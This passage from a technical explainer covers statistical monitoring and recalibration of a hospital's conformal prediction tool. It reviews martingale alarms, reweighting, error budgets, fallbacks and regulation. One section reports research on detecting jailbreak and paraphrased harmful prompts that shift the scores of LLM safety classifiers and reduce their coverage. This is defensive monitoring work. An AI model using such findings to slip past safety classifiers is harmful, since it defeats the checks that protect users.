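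For an error probability γ in one direction, the limit is 1/(γr), where r is the probability that the detector would raise no alarm until t if there were no shift. When t is the true time, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of rejecting it by γr. Dividing by r shows that the error probability, given no alarm until t, is at most γ. For the hospital, r is at least 0.99, so it is safe to use 0.99, which gives a limit of about 20 when γ = 0.05.

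For recalibration, only the backward test matters, because it rules out candidates that are too late. The hospital can treat every case after the last remaining candidate as new. By the earlier delay formula, distinguishing a miss rate of 20% from one of 10% with 95% confidence takes about ln(20)/0.0444, or 68 outcomes. The confidence set is most useful when the alarm was slow, because more cases are then usable. If the alarm came 200 outcomes after the shift, that leaves at best about 130. After a quiet year, when the restarting bettors take about eight days to raise the alarm, there might be more than 700.

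The hospital should not calibrate on the cases that helped set off the alarm as if they were an ordinary sample, because the alarm comes only after an unusual run. In a miss test, wealth rises only on a miss, so the last case before the alarm is always a miss. A threshold based on such cases tends to be too high. It is better to use them to retrain the model and to calibrate on cases that arrive afterwards.

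*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) offers an alternative way to locate the change when the sample size is fixed in advance. The method shuffles the cases before a candidate time among themselves, does the same with those after it, and compares the original order with the shuffled ones. If the candidate is the true time, all these orders are equally likely. Hore and Ramdas also prove that every distribution-free confidence set for this problem is a version of their method. The method is not valid at an alarm, because the data then determine the sample size, but it would suit an audit, planned before launch, of the first 5,000 patients.

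All these methods assume one abrupt shift. If patients change gradually over months, there is no single T to find, and even the newest cases may be slightly out of date.

### Reweighting and the two martingales of WATCH

The hospital may not need new data if only the mix of patients has changed. Under the healthier intake, 80% of admissions are stable instead of 50%, while each group's outcomes stay the same. The hospital can weight each stable calibration case by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each frail one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives the calibration scores the same distribution as the new patients' scores. Weighting loses some precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 999 weighted cases are equivalent to about 735 unweighted ones.

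WATCH, the monitor that Prinster and colleagues built, applies this correction automatically. It runs two martingales side by side.

The first test uses only inputs, scoring each new case by its distance from the nearest earlier input. It can therefore detect a change in which cases arrive but not in their outcomes. When the test's wealth crosses a set level, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and these estimates become the weights.

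The second martingale bets on the scores of true answers. It uses ordinary p-values at first and weighted ones once the correction has started. If the weights are right and the probability of each answer given the input is unchanged, the weighted p-values are uniform and the bets stay fair. Together, the results of the two martingales suggest a diagnosis.

| Inputs | Weighted scores | Diagnosis | Response |
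|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | No shift detected | None |
| Alarm | Silent | Covariate shift that the weights can correct | Keep the weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights | Collect outcomes for the new kinds of patient |
| Silent | Alarm | Concept shift: outcomes have changed for the same inputs | Recalibrate or retrain |

The new infection would fall in the last row, since it doesn't change the inputs. The third row is less certain. A new scanner might change the inputs and the outcomes together, and the two martingales can't distinguish that from an extreme covariate shift. A badly trained classifier would also produce an alarm in that row, because the hypothesis being tested includes the assumption that the weights are accurate. The input martingale may also raise no alarm only because the change in inputs is small.

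Prinster and colleagues tested the benign case on a survey of medical spending, with a simulated change in the population after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Coverage of the ordinary prediction intervals rose above its 90% target, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm on average over 200 runs, and its intervals became narrower while coverage stayed at 90%. On photographs with artificial brightness changes, WATCH raised an alarm at the strongest level of corruption but not at mild or moderate levels.

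The weighted martingale detected concept shifts faster than the risk test by Podkopaev and Ramdas when both were set to a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it took 116 outcomes against the risk test's 537 on the medical data, 190 against 603 on bicycle rentals, and 173 against 803 on superconductors. The risk test is slower partly because it ignores shifts that do no harm.

Early versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are right, but a counterexample with three observations disproved this. The corrected theorem requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Independent patients satisfy this condition even if the mix of patients changes, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

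### When a new threshold is not enough

After a concept shift, a new threshold restores coverage but may make the sets useless. Under the new infection, 30% of stable patients go to intensive care, an outcome the model gives a probability of 0.08. If the hospital recalibrates on 999 new cases, about 15% of all true answers have a score of 0.92, so the new threshold, the 900th smallest score, is 0.92. No outcome for any patient scores higher than that. Every set therefore contains all three outcomes, which gives 100% coverage but no information.

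Retraining can recover some of the information. Suppose the new model gives stable patients the correct probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 for recovery, deterioration and intensive care, and leaves the probabilities for frail patients unchanged. Recalibration then gives a threshold of 0.80. Stable patients still get all three outcomes, because their outcomes have become harder to predict. Frail patients get two, because recovery scores 0.90, which is above the threshold. The sets cover 95% of patients and contain 2.5 outcomes on average, compared with two before the infection.

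Retraining also requires more data, because the model and the threshold need separate cases. The hospital can train on the new cases from before the alarm and calibrate on those that arrive after it.

Vovk and colleagues proposed their test as a signal to retrain. They split the training data into three folds. For each fold, they train a model on the other two and run a martingale first on the held-out fold and then on the new cases. Another model, trained on all three folds, makes the predictions that users see. The operator retrains when two of the three martingales have reached 100. If nothing has shifted, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03, and the probability that at least two do is at most 1.5%.

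In the wine experiment, 1,000 white wines were followed by 1,000 red ones. When the score was the true quality minus the predicted quality, the median alarm came after 55 red wines with a neural network and 70 with a random forest. When the score was the absolute value of that difference, the delays rose to 88 and 222. A signed score can therefore be much better for monitoring, even where the prediction intervals use the absolute error.

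Because wealth falls over quiet periods, their full scheme adds a second alarm. One version uses a statistic called CUSUM, which compares the current wealth with its lowest earlier value. For a planned lifespan of a million cases, they found by simulation that an alarm level of 400,000 keeps each CUSUM's false-alarm probability below 1%. The operator retrains if two of the three CUSUMs reach that level, and the total false-alarm probability is at most 3%. Otherwise the operator retrains on a date fixed in advance. A million cases would take the hospital 27 years, so the hospital would choose a shorter lifespan and repeat the simulation.

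A second version uses the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up the growth in wealth since every earlier case. It controls the average time to a false alarm instead. In simulations without a shift, models lasted 1.1 million cases on average, but a quarter needed retraining before 320,000. Such early retraining is awkward for a hospital that needs staff and approval to do it.

The wine experiments measured how soon the alarms came but did not test how well a retrained model performs. Vovk and colleagues suggest choosing the retraining data by running a martingale backwards from the newest case until it detects a change. The 2026 confidence set uses a similar backward test and adds a coverage guarantee.

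### Error rates over many cycles

Each recalibration can go wrong by chance. If a hospital accepts a 1% risk of an unlucky calibration set each time, its risk of getting at least one over ten recalibrations is 9.6%. Dubey and Huo (*Certified Adaptive Refresh*, 2026) show how to keep the total risk fixed however many recalibrations there are. They apply the method to a service that answers questions from documents stored at several sites, but it works for any conformal system.

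They use the term "certificate" for the upper bound on the miss rate after a calibration. This bound comes from the same Beta law as the hospital's 12.3% and serves as the allowance for the miss test. The operator follows three rules.

The operator picks the new model before drawing the calibration cases. In a simulation with a 10% target, trying several models on the same calibration cases and keeping the one with the lowest threshold raised the average miss rate to 12.5% with five candidates and 15.9% with a hundred. Drawing fresh cases after the choice kept it at 10%.

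All certificates share a total error probability δcal. Each recalibration attempt uses up its share, even if the operator discards the result. Otherwise the hospital could recalibrate repeatedly until it got an overly favorable certificate.

The model, threshold, allowance and bet must be set before the next case arrives. In a simulation where the allowance was set after checking whether the case was a miss, the monitor raised false alarms in 15% of runs, against a limit of 5%.

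If the operator knows there will be at most R attempts, each can receive δcal/R. If there is no limit, attempt r can receive 6δcal/(π²r²), because these shares add up to δcal. The table shows the hospital's resulting allowance with δcal = 0.01 and 999 fresh cases for each attempt.

| Attempt | 1% for each attempt | 1% split over ten attempts | 1% for unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.3% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
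| 2nd | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| 5th | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| 10th | 12.3% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Risk of any wrong certificate in ten | 9.6% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

The hospital can offset the rising allowance with more data. To bring the tenth back to 12.3%, it would need about 2,800 fresh cases, which take 28 days to collect.

A single wealth process runs through all the model changes, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/δe. Dubey and Huo prove that

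P(ever raising a false alarm) ≤ δe + δcal,

where a false alarm is one that sounds although no deployed version has drifted above its allowance. For the proof, imagine that the wealth drops to zero as soon as a wrong certificate enters service. This reduced wealth is never expected to grow, so Ville's inequality bounds its chance of reaching 1/δe by δe. The real wealth differs from it only if some certificate is wrong, which has probability at most δcal. With δe = δcal = 0.01, the hospital's alarm level stays at 100 and its total risk is 2%.

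The bound assumes that the cases a certificate covers resemble the fresh cases it is based on. This must hold for each deployed version separately, so the data may change freely between versions.

### What the experiments on model changes found

Dubey and Huo tested the alarm on saved scores from Qwen2.5, an open language model, answering ten-option multiple-choice questions. After 500 questions, the stream switched to a single subject. A separate audit determined whether the switch had raised the miss rate above the allowance. With a total error budget of 5%, the alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful switch and never sounded in the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch.

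The separation was this clean partly because of the experiment's design. The stream repeated a fixed pool of 30 questions per subject, and many of the harmful switches raised the miss rate far above the allowance. The prediction sets were also very large, averaging 8.6 of the ten options before any switch, so the result is stronger evidence that the alarm works than that the sets are useful.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the model with a smaller one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% when they calibrated the smaller model on its own fresh scores, but rose to 15.4% when they used the old model's scores. The smaller model gives true answers higher scores, so the old model's threshold was too low for it.

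The alarm did not sound in any of the 200 runs with the wrong threshold. Each certificate used only 100 cases, so the 15.4% miss rate was within the 17.5% allowance. The monitor would not have caught the mistake, so coverage here depended on following the right order.

In another set of runs, the subject of the questions drifted, and rising wealth triggered the model change. The new calibration cases were unused but came from the original subjects. The miss rate stayed above 20%, and the new version exceeded its allowance in all 200 runs in each direction of the swap. The alarm sounded in 92.5% to 95.5% of runs. Calibration cases must therefore be unused and come from after the shift. The method does not guarantee that coverage recovers after an alarm.

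### Keeping or resetting the wealth

Dubey and Huo carry the wealth over from one version to the next by default. This is sensible for a planned upgrade, because it preserves evidence of excess misses and requires nothing extra from the operator. The operator can also act on the wealth before it reaches the alarm level. In the drift experiment, a wealth of a tenth of that level triggered the model change. The hospital could start recalibrating at a wealth of 10, which would use one certificate but none of δe.

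After an alarm, carrying the wealth over no longer works for a gate, because the wealth has already reached 100 and can't trigger a new alarm. To reopen the gate with a working alarm, the hospital has to start a new wealth process at 1.

Each restart needs its own share of δe. If the hospital uses the same declining shares as for certificates, the alarm level of the m-th test is about 164 × m², or about 16,400 for the tenth. The higher level and the wider allowance both slow detection. With an ideal bet, the first test would detect a doubling of the miss rate after about 230 outcomes and the tenth after about 720.

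Resetting the test with the same false-alarm limit in each cycle keeps every test as fast as the first, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of cycles. A limit of 1% per cycle allows a risk of up to 10% over ten cycles. That may be acceptable if the hospital states that the limit applies to each cycle separately. For a tool that will need recalibration every few months, a per-cycle limit may be better than a lifetime limit that makes later alarms slow.

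### Waiting for alarms or adjusting all the time

The hospital could avoid this cycle by using a moving threshold, which rises after each miss and falls slightly after each covered case. This prevents many misses when the shift is small. The table uses the length-of-stay example with a step size of 0.05. The alarm figures come from the earlier miss test with an allowance of 12.3%.

| Miss rate after the shift, at the old threshold | Extra misses before an alarm | Extra misses with a moving threshold |
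|---|---|---|
| 13% | 620 | 3 |
| 15% | 72 | 5 |
| 20% | 19 | 9 |

The alarm column does not include the time the hospital needs to collect new cases after an alarm. The moving threshold can easily correct a small shift because it does not require proof that a shift occurred.

Its weakness is that it keeps moving when nothing changes. By a rough calculation, the true miss rate at any moment differs from 10% by about 1.6 percentage points on average, however long the tool runs. A threshold based only on new cases gets that close after about 230 cases and keeps improving, with an average error of about 0.8 points at 999 cases.

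Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, base their argument for restarts on this kind of error. They argue that a good long-run average can hide bad predictions. For example, a tool could return every possible outcome for nine patients and an empty set for the tenth, then repeat. It would cover exactly 90% of patients without using any data about them. They instead measure regret, which is the sum over all cases of the gap between 90% and the probability of coverage given everything that happened before. This tool is off by 10 percentage points for nine patients and by 90 for the tenth, an average of 18.

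DriftOCP uses drift detection to decide which past cases to keep for calibration. When the model is trained on separate data, its regret is provably the lowest possible in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for both abrupt shifts and smooth drift, and users need not specify which to expect. The proof assumes independent cases, but the moving threshold's long-run guarantee does not, so the moving threshold is safer when outcomes depend on one another, as in an epidemic.

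When the date of a shift is known, as when a hospital replaces a scanner, the hospital can restart calibration without waiting for an alarm. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied such shifts in electricity markets and at a central bank. After Australia began settling electricity trades every five minutes, a 90% interval based on earlier errors contained the outcome on only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

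Li compares two ways to restart. One discards all earlier scores and recalculates the threshold from the n new ones. For independent scores, the next interval's coverage is then off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and no method can achieve a better order in the worst case, even when given the date of the shift. The other restarts a moving threshold. The miss rate over a finished period then differs from its target by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, but there is no guarantee for the next interval. A clinician deciding about one patient needs a guarantee for the next interval, while a guarantee over the whole period may be enough for an auditor reviewing a past quarter.

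After a simulated shift of five standard deviations, the recalculated threshold was 3.5 points off on average at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 points for the best of five adaptive methods that did not use the date of the shift. The real shifts were mostly smaller. The recalculated threshold did worse than an ordinary moving threshold after one market reform, and worse than all five adaptive methods after central bank decisions. Restarting the moving threshold gave a detectable gain at only one of nine announced dates.

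Discarding data when little has changed can make the interval's width much less accurate. Under Li's bound, the error in the width can grow in proportion to the square root of total cases divided by new cases. If the hospital restarts with 100 new cases and discards 999 good ones, that factor is about 3.3. A date on the calendar is therefore a reason to compare the new scores with the old ones before discarding anything.

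Other shifts recur, as when a hospital sees one pattern of admissions every winter and another every summer. A restart might then discard last winter's cases just before they became useful again. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, keep a separate collection of scores and a separate adaptive miss rate for each recurring state. A second model estimates the probability of each state. The method then combines the prediction sets for the most likely states, adding states until their total probability reaches 90%. Long-run coverage holds even if the second model is wrong, but the method anticipates a shift only if that model predicts it.

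The hospital can also do both, using a moving threshold for patients and running the alarm on a frozen copy. Dubey and Huo ran a moving and a fixed threshold on the same scores. When the questions switched to philosophy, the moving threshold missed 10.7% of the correct answers, while the fixed one missed 48.6%. The moving threshold's sets contained an average of 8.9 of the ten options. The alarm on the fixed threshold went off in every run.

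## Running the gate where errors are costly

When the gate closes, the hospital still admits 100 patients a day, so staff need to know beforehand what those patients get instead of a trusted prediction set. The fallback also affects the choice of δ, because δ limits how often the hospital uses the fallback when nothing has changed.

### What patients get when the gate closes

The simplest fallback is for the tool to abstain, so that clinicians assess patients as they did before the hospital adopted it. No decision then depends on the model, but the hospital loses any benefit the tool brought. Returning all three outcomes for every patient has the same effect.

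A senior clinician can instead review every case. At ten minutes each, 100 admissions a day take almost 17 hours of senior time, so a hospital may manage this for a week or two but not for months. Reviewers should write down their own assessment before they look at the tool's set, because the set can sway them even if they don't trust it.

Using wider sets is less burdensome. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold so that the sets would have missed the true outcome for only 5% of calibration patients. If the scores are normally distributed and a shift has doubled the original miss rate from 10% to 20%, the wider sets miss about 11%. The benefit depends on the kind of shift, however. Under the new infection, wider sets help the affected patients only once every set contains all three outcomes. The hospital therefore needs to test the wider sets' miss rate separately.

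Going back to an older model makes sense if a new version of the tool caused the fault, but much less sense if the patients have changed, because the older model learned from patients from even earlier. The older model also needs a threshold based on its own recent scores. The hospital can run it in the background from the start, so that its miss rate is already on record if staff need to switch to it.

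### Setting δ by the cost of a false alarm

Take one extra miss as the unit of cost, and let F be the cost of a false alarm in that unit. Let s be the chance that the miss rate rises during the life of the calibration, and x the size of the rise. The expected cost is then about

(1 − s) × δ × F + s × x × ln(1/δ)/KL,

where the second term uses the earlier formula for the detection delay. A smaller δ lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest at

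δ = s/(1 − s) × (x/KL)/F.

If the miss rate rises from 10% to 12% and the allowance is 10%, x/KL is 0.02/0.0021, or about 9.5. With δ = 0.01, the test needs 2,190 outcomes to raise the alarm, which takes about 22 days and allows 44 extra misses. With δ = 0.10, the delay and the number of extra misses are both halved.

The table compares these two settings when a shift has a 50% chance of occurring. It assumes that wider sets count as 2% of a miss per patient, that review and withdrawal each count as 10% of a miss, and that recalibration takes ten days. Withdrawal lasts 100 days because the hospital must also wait for outside approval.

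| Fallback | Patients affected by a false alarm | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Expected cost at δ = 0.01 | Expected cost at δ = 0.10 | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sets | 1,000 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Human review | 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 16 | 0.10 |
| Withdrawal until outside approval | 10,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 61 | 0.01 |

The hospital's δ of 0.01 is therefore right only if a false alarm does as much harm as roughly 950 misses. The more harm a miss does compared with the fallback, the smaller F becomes and the larger δ should be, so a small δ is not necessarily the cautious choice, though people often treat it as one.

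The per-patient costs are invented, and clinicians would have to supply real ones. The best δ also depends on the shift. If the miss rate doubles, x/KL is only 2.3, so the best δ with human review falls to about 0.02. The formula also doesn't account for frequent false alarms making staff less willing to respond, which is a good reason to keep δ well below 0.48.

The hospital can use one wealth process to trigger two fallbacks, starting human review when the wealth reaches 10 and withdrawing the tool when it reaches 100. If the miss rate stays within the allowance, Ville's inequality implies that the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Review starts in about half the time it takes to reach the withdrawal threshold.

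### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some patients

A 30-day lag between prediction and outcome adds 60 extra misses to the 44 that occur without the lag when the miss rate rises to 12%, and 300 to the 10 when it doubles. Late outcomes add the most misses after large shifts, which the test would otherwise catch within about a day. An unlabelled input test is most worth running as an additional alarm for these shifts, despite its blind spots.

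The order in which outcomes arrive can cause false alarms. Suppose staff record a transfer to intensive care on the day it happens but wait five days before recording a recovery or a deterioration on the ward. If 60% of frail patients go to intensive care, as the model predicts, there are 35 transfers among 100 admissions. Five of these are stable patients whose prediction sets missed the outcome. In the first days after launch, the recorded miss rate is therefore 5/35, or about 14%, although the true rate is 10%. The hospital can avoid this by waiting equally long for every patient and entering cases in order of admission.

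Some outcomes never arrive, for example because a patient moves to another hospital. If 5% of outcomes are missing and 10% of the rest are misses, the overall miss rate could be from 9.5% to 14.5%. An auditor who wants a safe upper limit should count every missing outcome as a miss.

If staff check only a random sample of outcomes, not every patient needs the same chance of being chosen. Let π be the probability of checking a given patient, fixed before the outcome is known. Let R be 1 if staff check the patient and 0 otherwise. The miss test then multiplies its wealth by

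1 + λ(R × M/π − b).

Since R/π averages 1, this factor has the same average as in the ordinary miss test, and the false-alarm bound still holds. A hospital could check every patient with a high predicted risk and one in five of the others, counting each miss among the others five times. The alarm would be slower, because the weighted counts vary more. If staff check only ten patients a day, each equally likely to be chosen, detecting a rise to 12% takes at least 219 days.

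### Treatment that changes the outcome

Suppose clinicians respond to the model's warnings by treating frail patients early, and another 10% of frail patients recover on the ward as a result. The prediction set for a frail patient excludes recovery, so each of these recoveries counts as a miss. The miss rate doubles to 20% among frail patients and rises to 15% overall. The extra misses caused by successful treatment will eventually trigger the test's alarm.

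A coverage claim has to specify which outcome it concerns. If it concerns the outcome under the care patients receive, the calibration cases should come from a period when clinicians were already using the tool. A trial in which clinicians don't see the predictions can't show how using the tool changes outcomes. If the claim concerns the outcome without extra treatment, that outcome is observed only in patients who didn't get extra treatment, and they are not typical.

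Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study the second kind of claim. Their motivating example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that leads clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk, so the tool's overall error rate among them can change merely because clinicians trust it more. Feng and colleagues instead monitor the relationship between predicted risk and outcome. They prove that a monitor restricted to untreated patients remains valid if either of two conditions holds.

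- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The comparison can also take account of other recorded information.
- Clinicians use information that the records lack, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 60% of all patients with a certain prediction would deteriorate without treatment, compared with 50% of the untreated ones. If the second figure rises to 58% and the gap is still ten points, the first has risen to 68%.

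The hospital can apply the first condition to prediction sets by giving each combination of predicted probabilities its own allowance and betting only on untreated patients. Each set depends only on those probabilities, so among patients with a given prediction, the sets miss the outcomes of untreated patients as often as they would miss everyone's if no one were treated. If clinicians treat everyone with a certain prediction, the test has no data on that group.

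Excessive trust in the tool can delay an alarm. In one set of simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody else. When the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because the patients who had changed most were missing from the monitored data. When the shift affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. One remedy Feng and colleagues mention is to withhold the tool's recommendation for randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

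They also simulated models that retrained during use. After a large shift, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because the model had already recovered. But retraining did not guarantee good calibration. With no shift, one type of retrained model set off the alarm in 19% to 24% of runs, against a target of 10%.

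The clinical evidence comes from a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. On records from a multi-hospital database, the monitor raised an alarm for the frozen version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This shows that the method can work on real records, but it is a single case, and the delay before the alarm can't be measured because nobody knows when the shift happened.

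### A test on deployed safety classifiers

Companies that run language models often screen prompts for harmful content with a second model, called a safety classifier. True labels rarely arrive in time to help. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm and a fallback for this setting, neither of which needs new labels.

The experiment ran every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. The shifts included paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, and known jailbreaks. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a frozen reference, using the largest gap between the two distribution functions. Leong set the alarm level by simulating streams without a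 shift.

In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with one classifier and 86 with another, so a delay measured on one model may not hold for the next.

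These figures measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. The prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful, so the scores would have moved even if the classifier had judged every prompt correctly. Leong did not test whether the monitor detects a loss of accuracy.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. They occurred in 2% to 9.5% of 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. Even a 2% chance per 500 prompts implies roughly an 87% chance of at least one false alarm over 50,000 prompts, which a busy service might handle in minutes. When Leong mixed in other harmless traffic, such as code and creative writing, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

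The fallback was to reweight the calibration cases, much as Prinster and colleagues do in WATCH, and to abstain whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one answer. The weights came from a model that compared prompts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, this model perfectly separated the calibration prompts from the new ones. It then scored every calibration case as equally unlike the new prompts and gave each the minimum weight, so the reweighting changed almost nothing.

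This collapse produces no error message. The effective sample size was at its maximum of 300, whereas trouble usually shows up as a low value. An operator should therefore log the weights themselves and treat identical weights as a sign that the fallback has failed.

Leong addressed this by compressing the embeddings from as many as 4,096 dimensions to 32 before estimating the weights. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. Leong did not repeat this on the other shifts or measure how often the system abstained. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the change went beyond the shift in inputs that weighting is meant to correct. The gains are encouraging but carry no coverage guarantee.

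### Available software

The operator gives MAPIE's OnlineMartingaleTest class a fitted model, then new cases with their true answers. The class runs the conformal test martingale with either a jumper strategy or a plug-in strategy. The plug-in strategy estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets that new p-values will follow it.

In MAPIE's example, δ is 0.05 and a shift begins after 1,080 cases. The jumper detected a mild shift after about 190 further cases and a large one after about 70, while the plug-in took about 410 and 170. On the stream without a shift, the jumper's wealth ended at 0.00013, so it would have had to grow about 150,000-fold from there to raise an alarm. A hospital that expects long periods without a shift should therefore add restarting bettors.

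Besides the gate, the hospital has to add a fallback and a miss test with an allowance. Feng and colleagues have also published code for their monitors, as has Leong.

### What the rules allow in December 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe each intended change, the method for developing, validating and implementing it, and its likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Healthcare Dive adds that every change must match the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use.

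A recalibration with fixed rules seems to fit well with the FDA's protocol for a change. The protocol has four parts, and the hospital's tool has an entry for each.

- Data management: 999 cases that arrive after the alarm and that nobody has used before.
- Re-training: none, because the model stays frozen.
- Performance evaluation: an upper bound on the miss rate, with a limit set in advance.
- Update procedures: who approves the new threshold, when the gate reopens and how to undo the change.

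A moving threshold is a harder case because it changes after every outcome. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. Retraining after a concept shift would need its own entry in the plan. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital buying a tool should ask whether the plan covers recalibration on local patients.

Advance approval can speed up detection as well as recovery. If it shortens a withdrawal from 100 days to ten, a false alarm causes 100 misses instead of 1,000. The best δ then increases from 0.01 to 0.10, and the delay in detecting a rise to 12% falls from 22 days to 11.

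Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a documented plan. The hospital's miss log and shift test would suit such a plan, though the article doesn't require any particular statistical method. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of medical devices can build the monitoring into the plans they already keep under medical device law. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the Act adds to that law and does not replace it.

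Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act covers high-risk systems already in use by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

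The Act, as adopted in 2024, counts a change as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment. Recalibrating by a procedure written into that assessment should therefore not require a new assessment. Providers of older tools have less certainty, because those tools may never have had such an assessment. Regulators are also trying to align their rules. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), an international forum of medical device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software.

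### A one-page record

The hospital should complete a record like this before launch and update the coverage claim as outcomes arrive. The entries use the miss test with restarting bettors and assume that 200 of the first 2,000 prediction sets missed the true outcome.

| Item | Entry for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Stream tested | Misses among all patients with settled outcomes, in order of admission. Allowance 12%, bet aimed at 15%, one new bettor each morning. |
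| δ | 0.01, because a false withdrawal costs about as much as 1,000 misses. The total false-alarm risk is about 3%, including an unlucky calibration set. |
| Smallest detectable shift | A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%. A rise to 12% will probably never raise an alarm. |
| Delay | For a rise to 15% after 30 quiet days: typically 25 days and 125 extra misses, and within about six weeks nine times in ten. |
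| Label lag | Outcomes enter the test on the evening of the same day. Each further day of lag would expose another 100 patients. Missing outcomes count as misses. |
| Fallback | At a wealth of 10, a senior clinician reviews every case. At 100, the hospital withdraws the tool until it has a new calibration and outside approval. |
| Recalibration budget | Up to ten recalibrations, each on 999 new cases from after the alarm. They share a 1% risk of a wrong certificate, which gives each an allowance of 13.2%. Each restarted test has its own δ of 0.01. |
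| Coverage claim | For outcomes under the care actually given: if new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, a trusted set misses with probability at most 10.3%, averaged over calibration sets. With 99% confidence, the average miss rate over the first 2,000 patients was at most 13.5%. The hospital claims no limit for patients who arrive after an undetected shift. |
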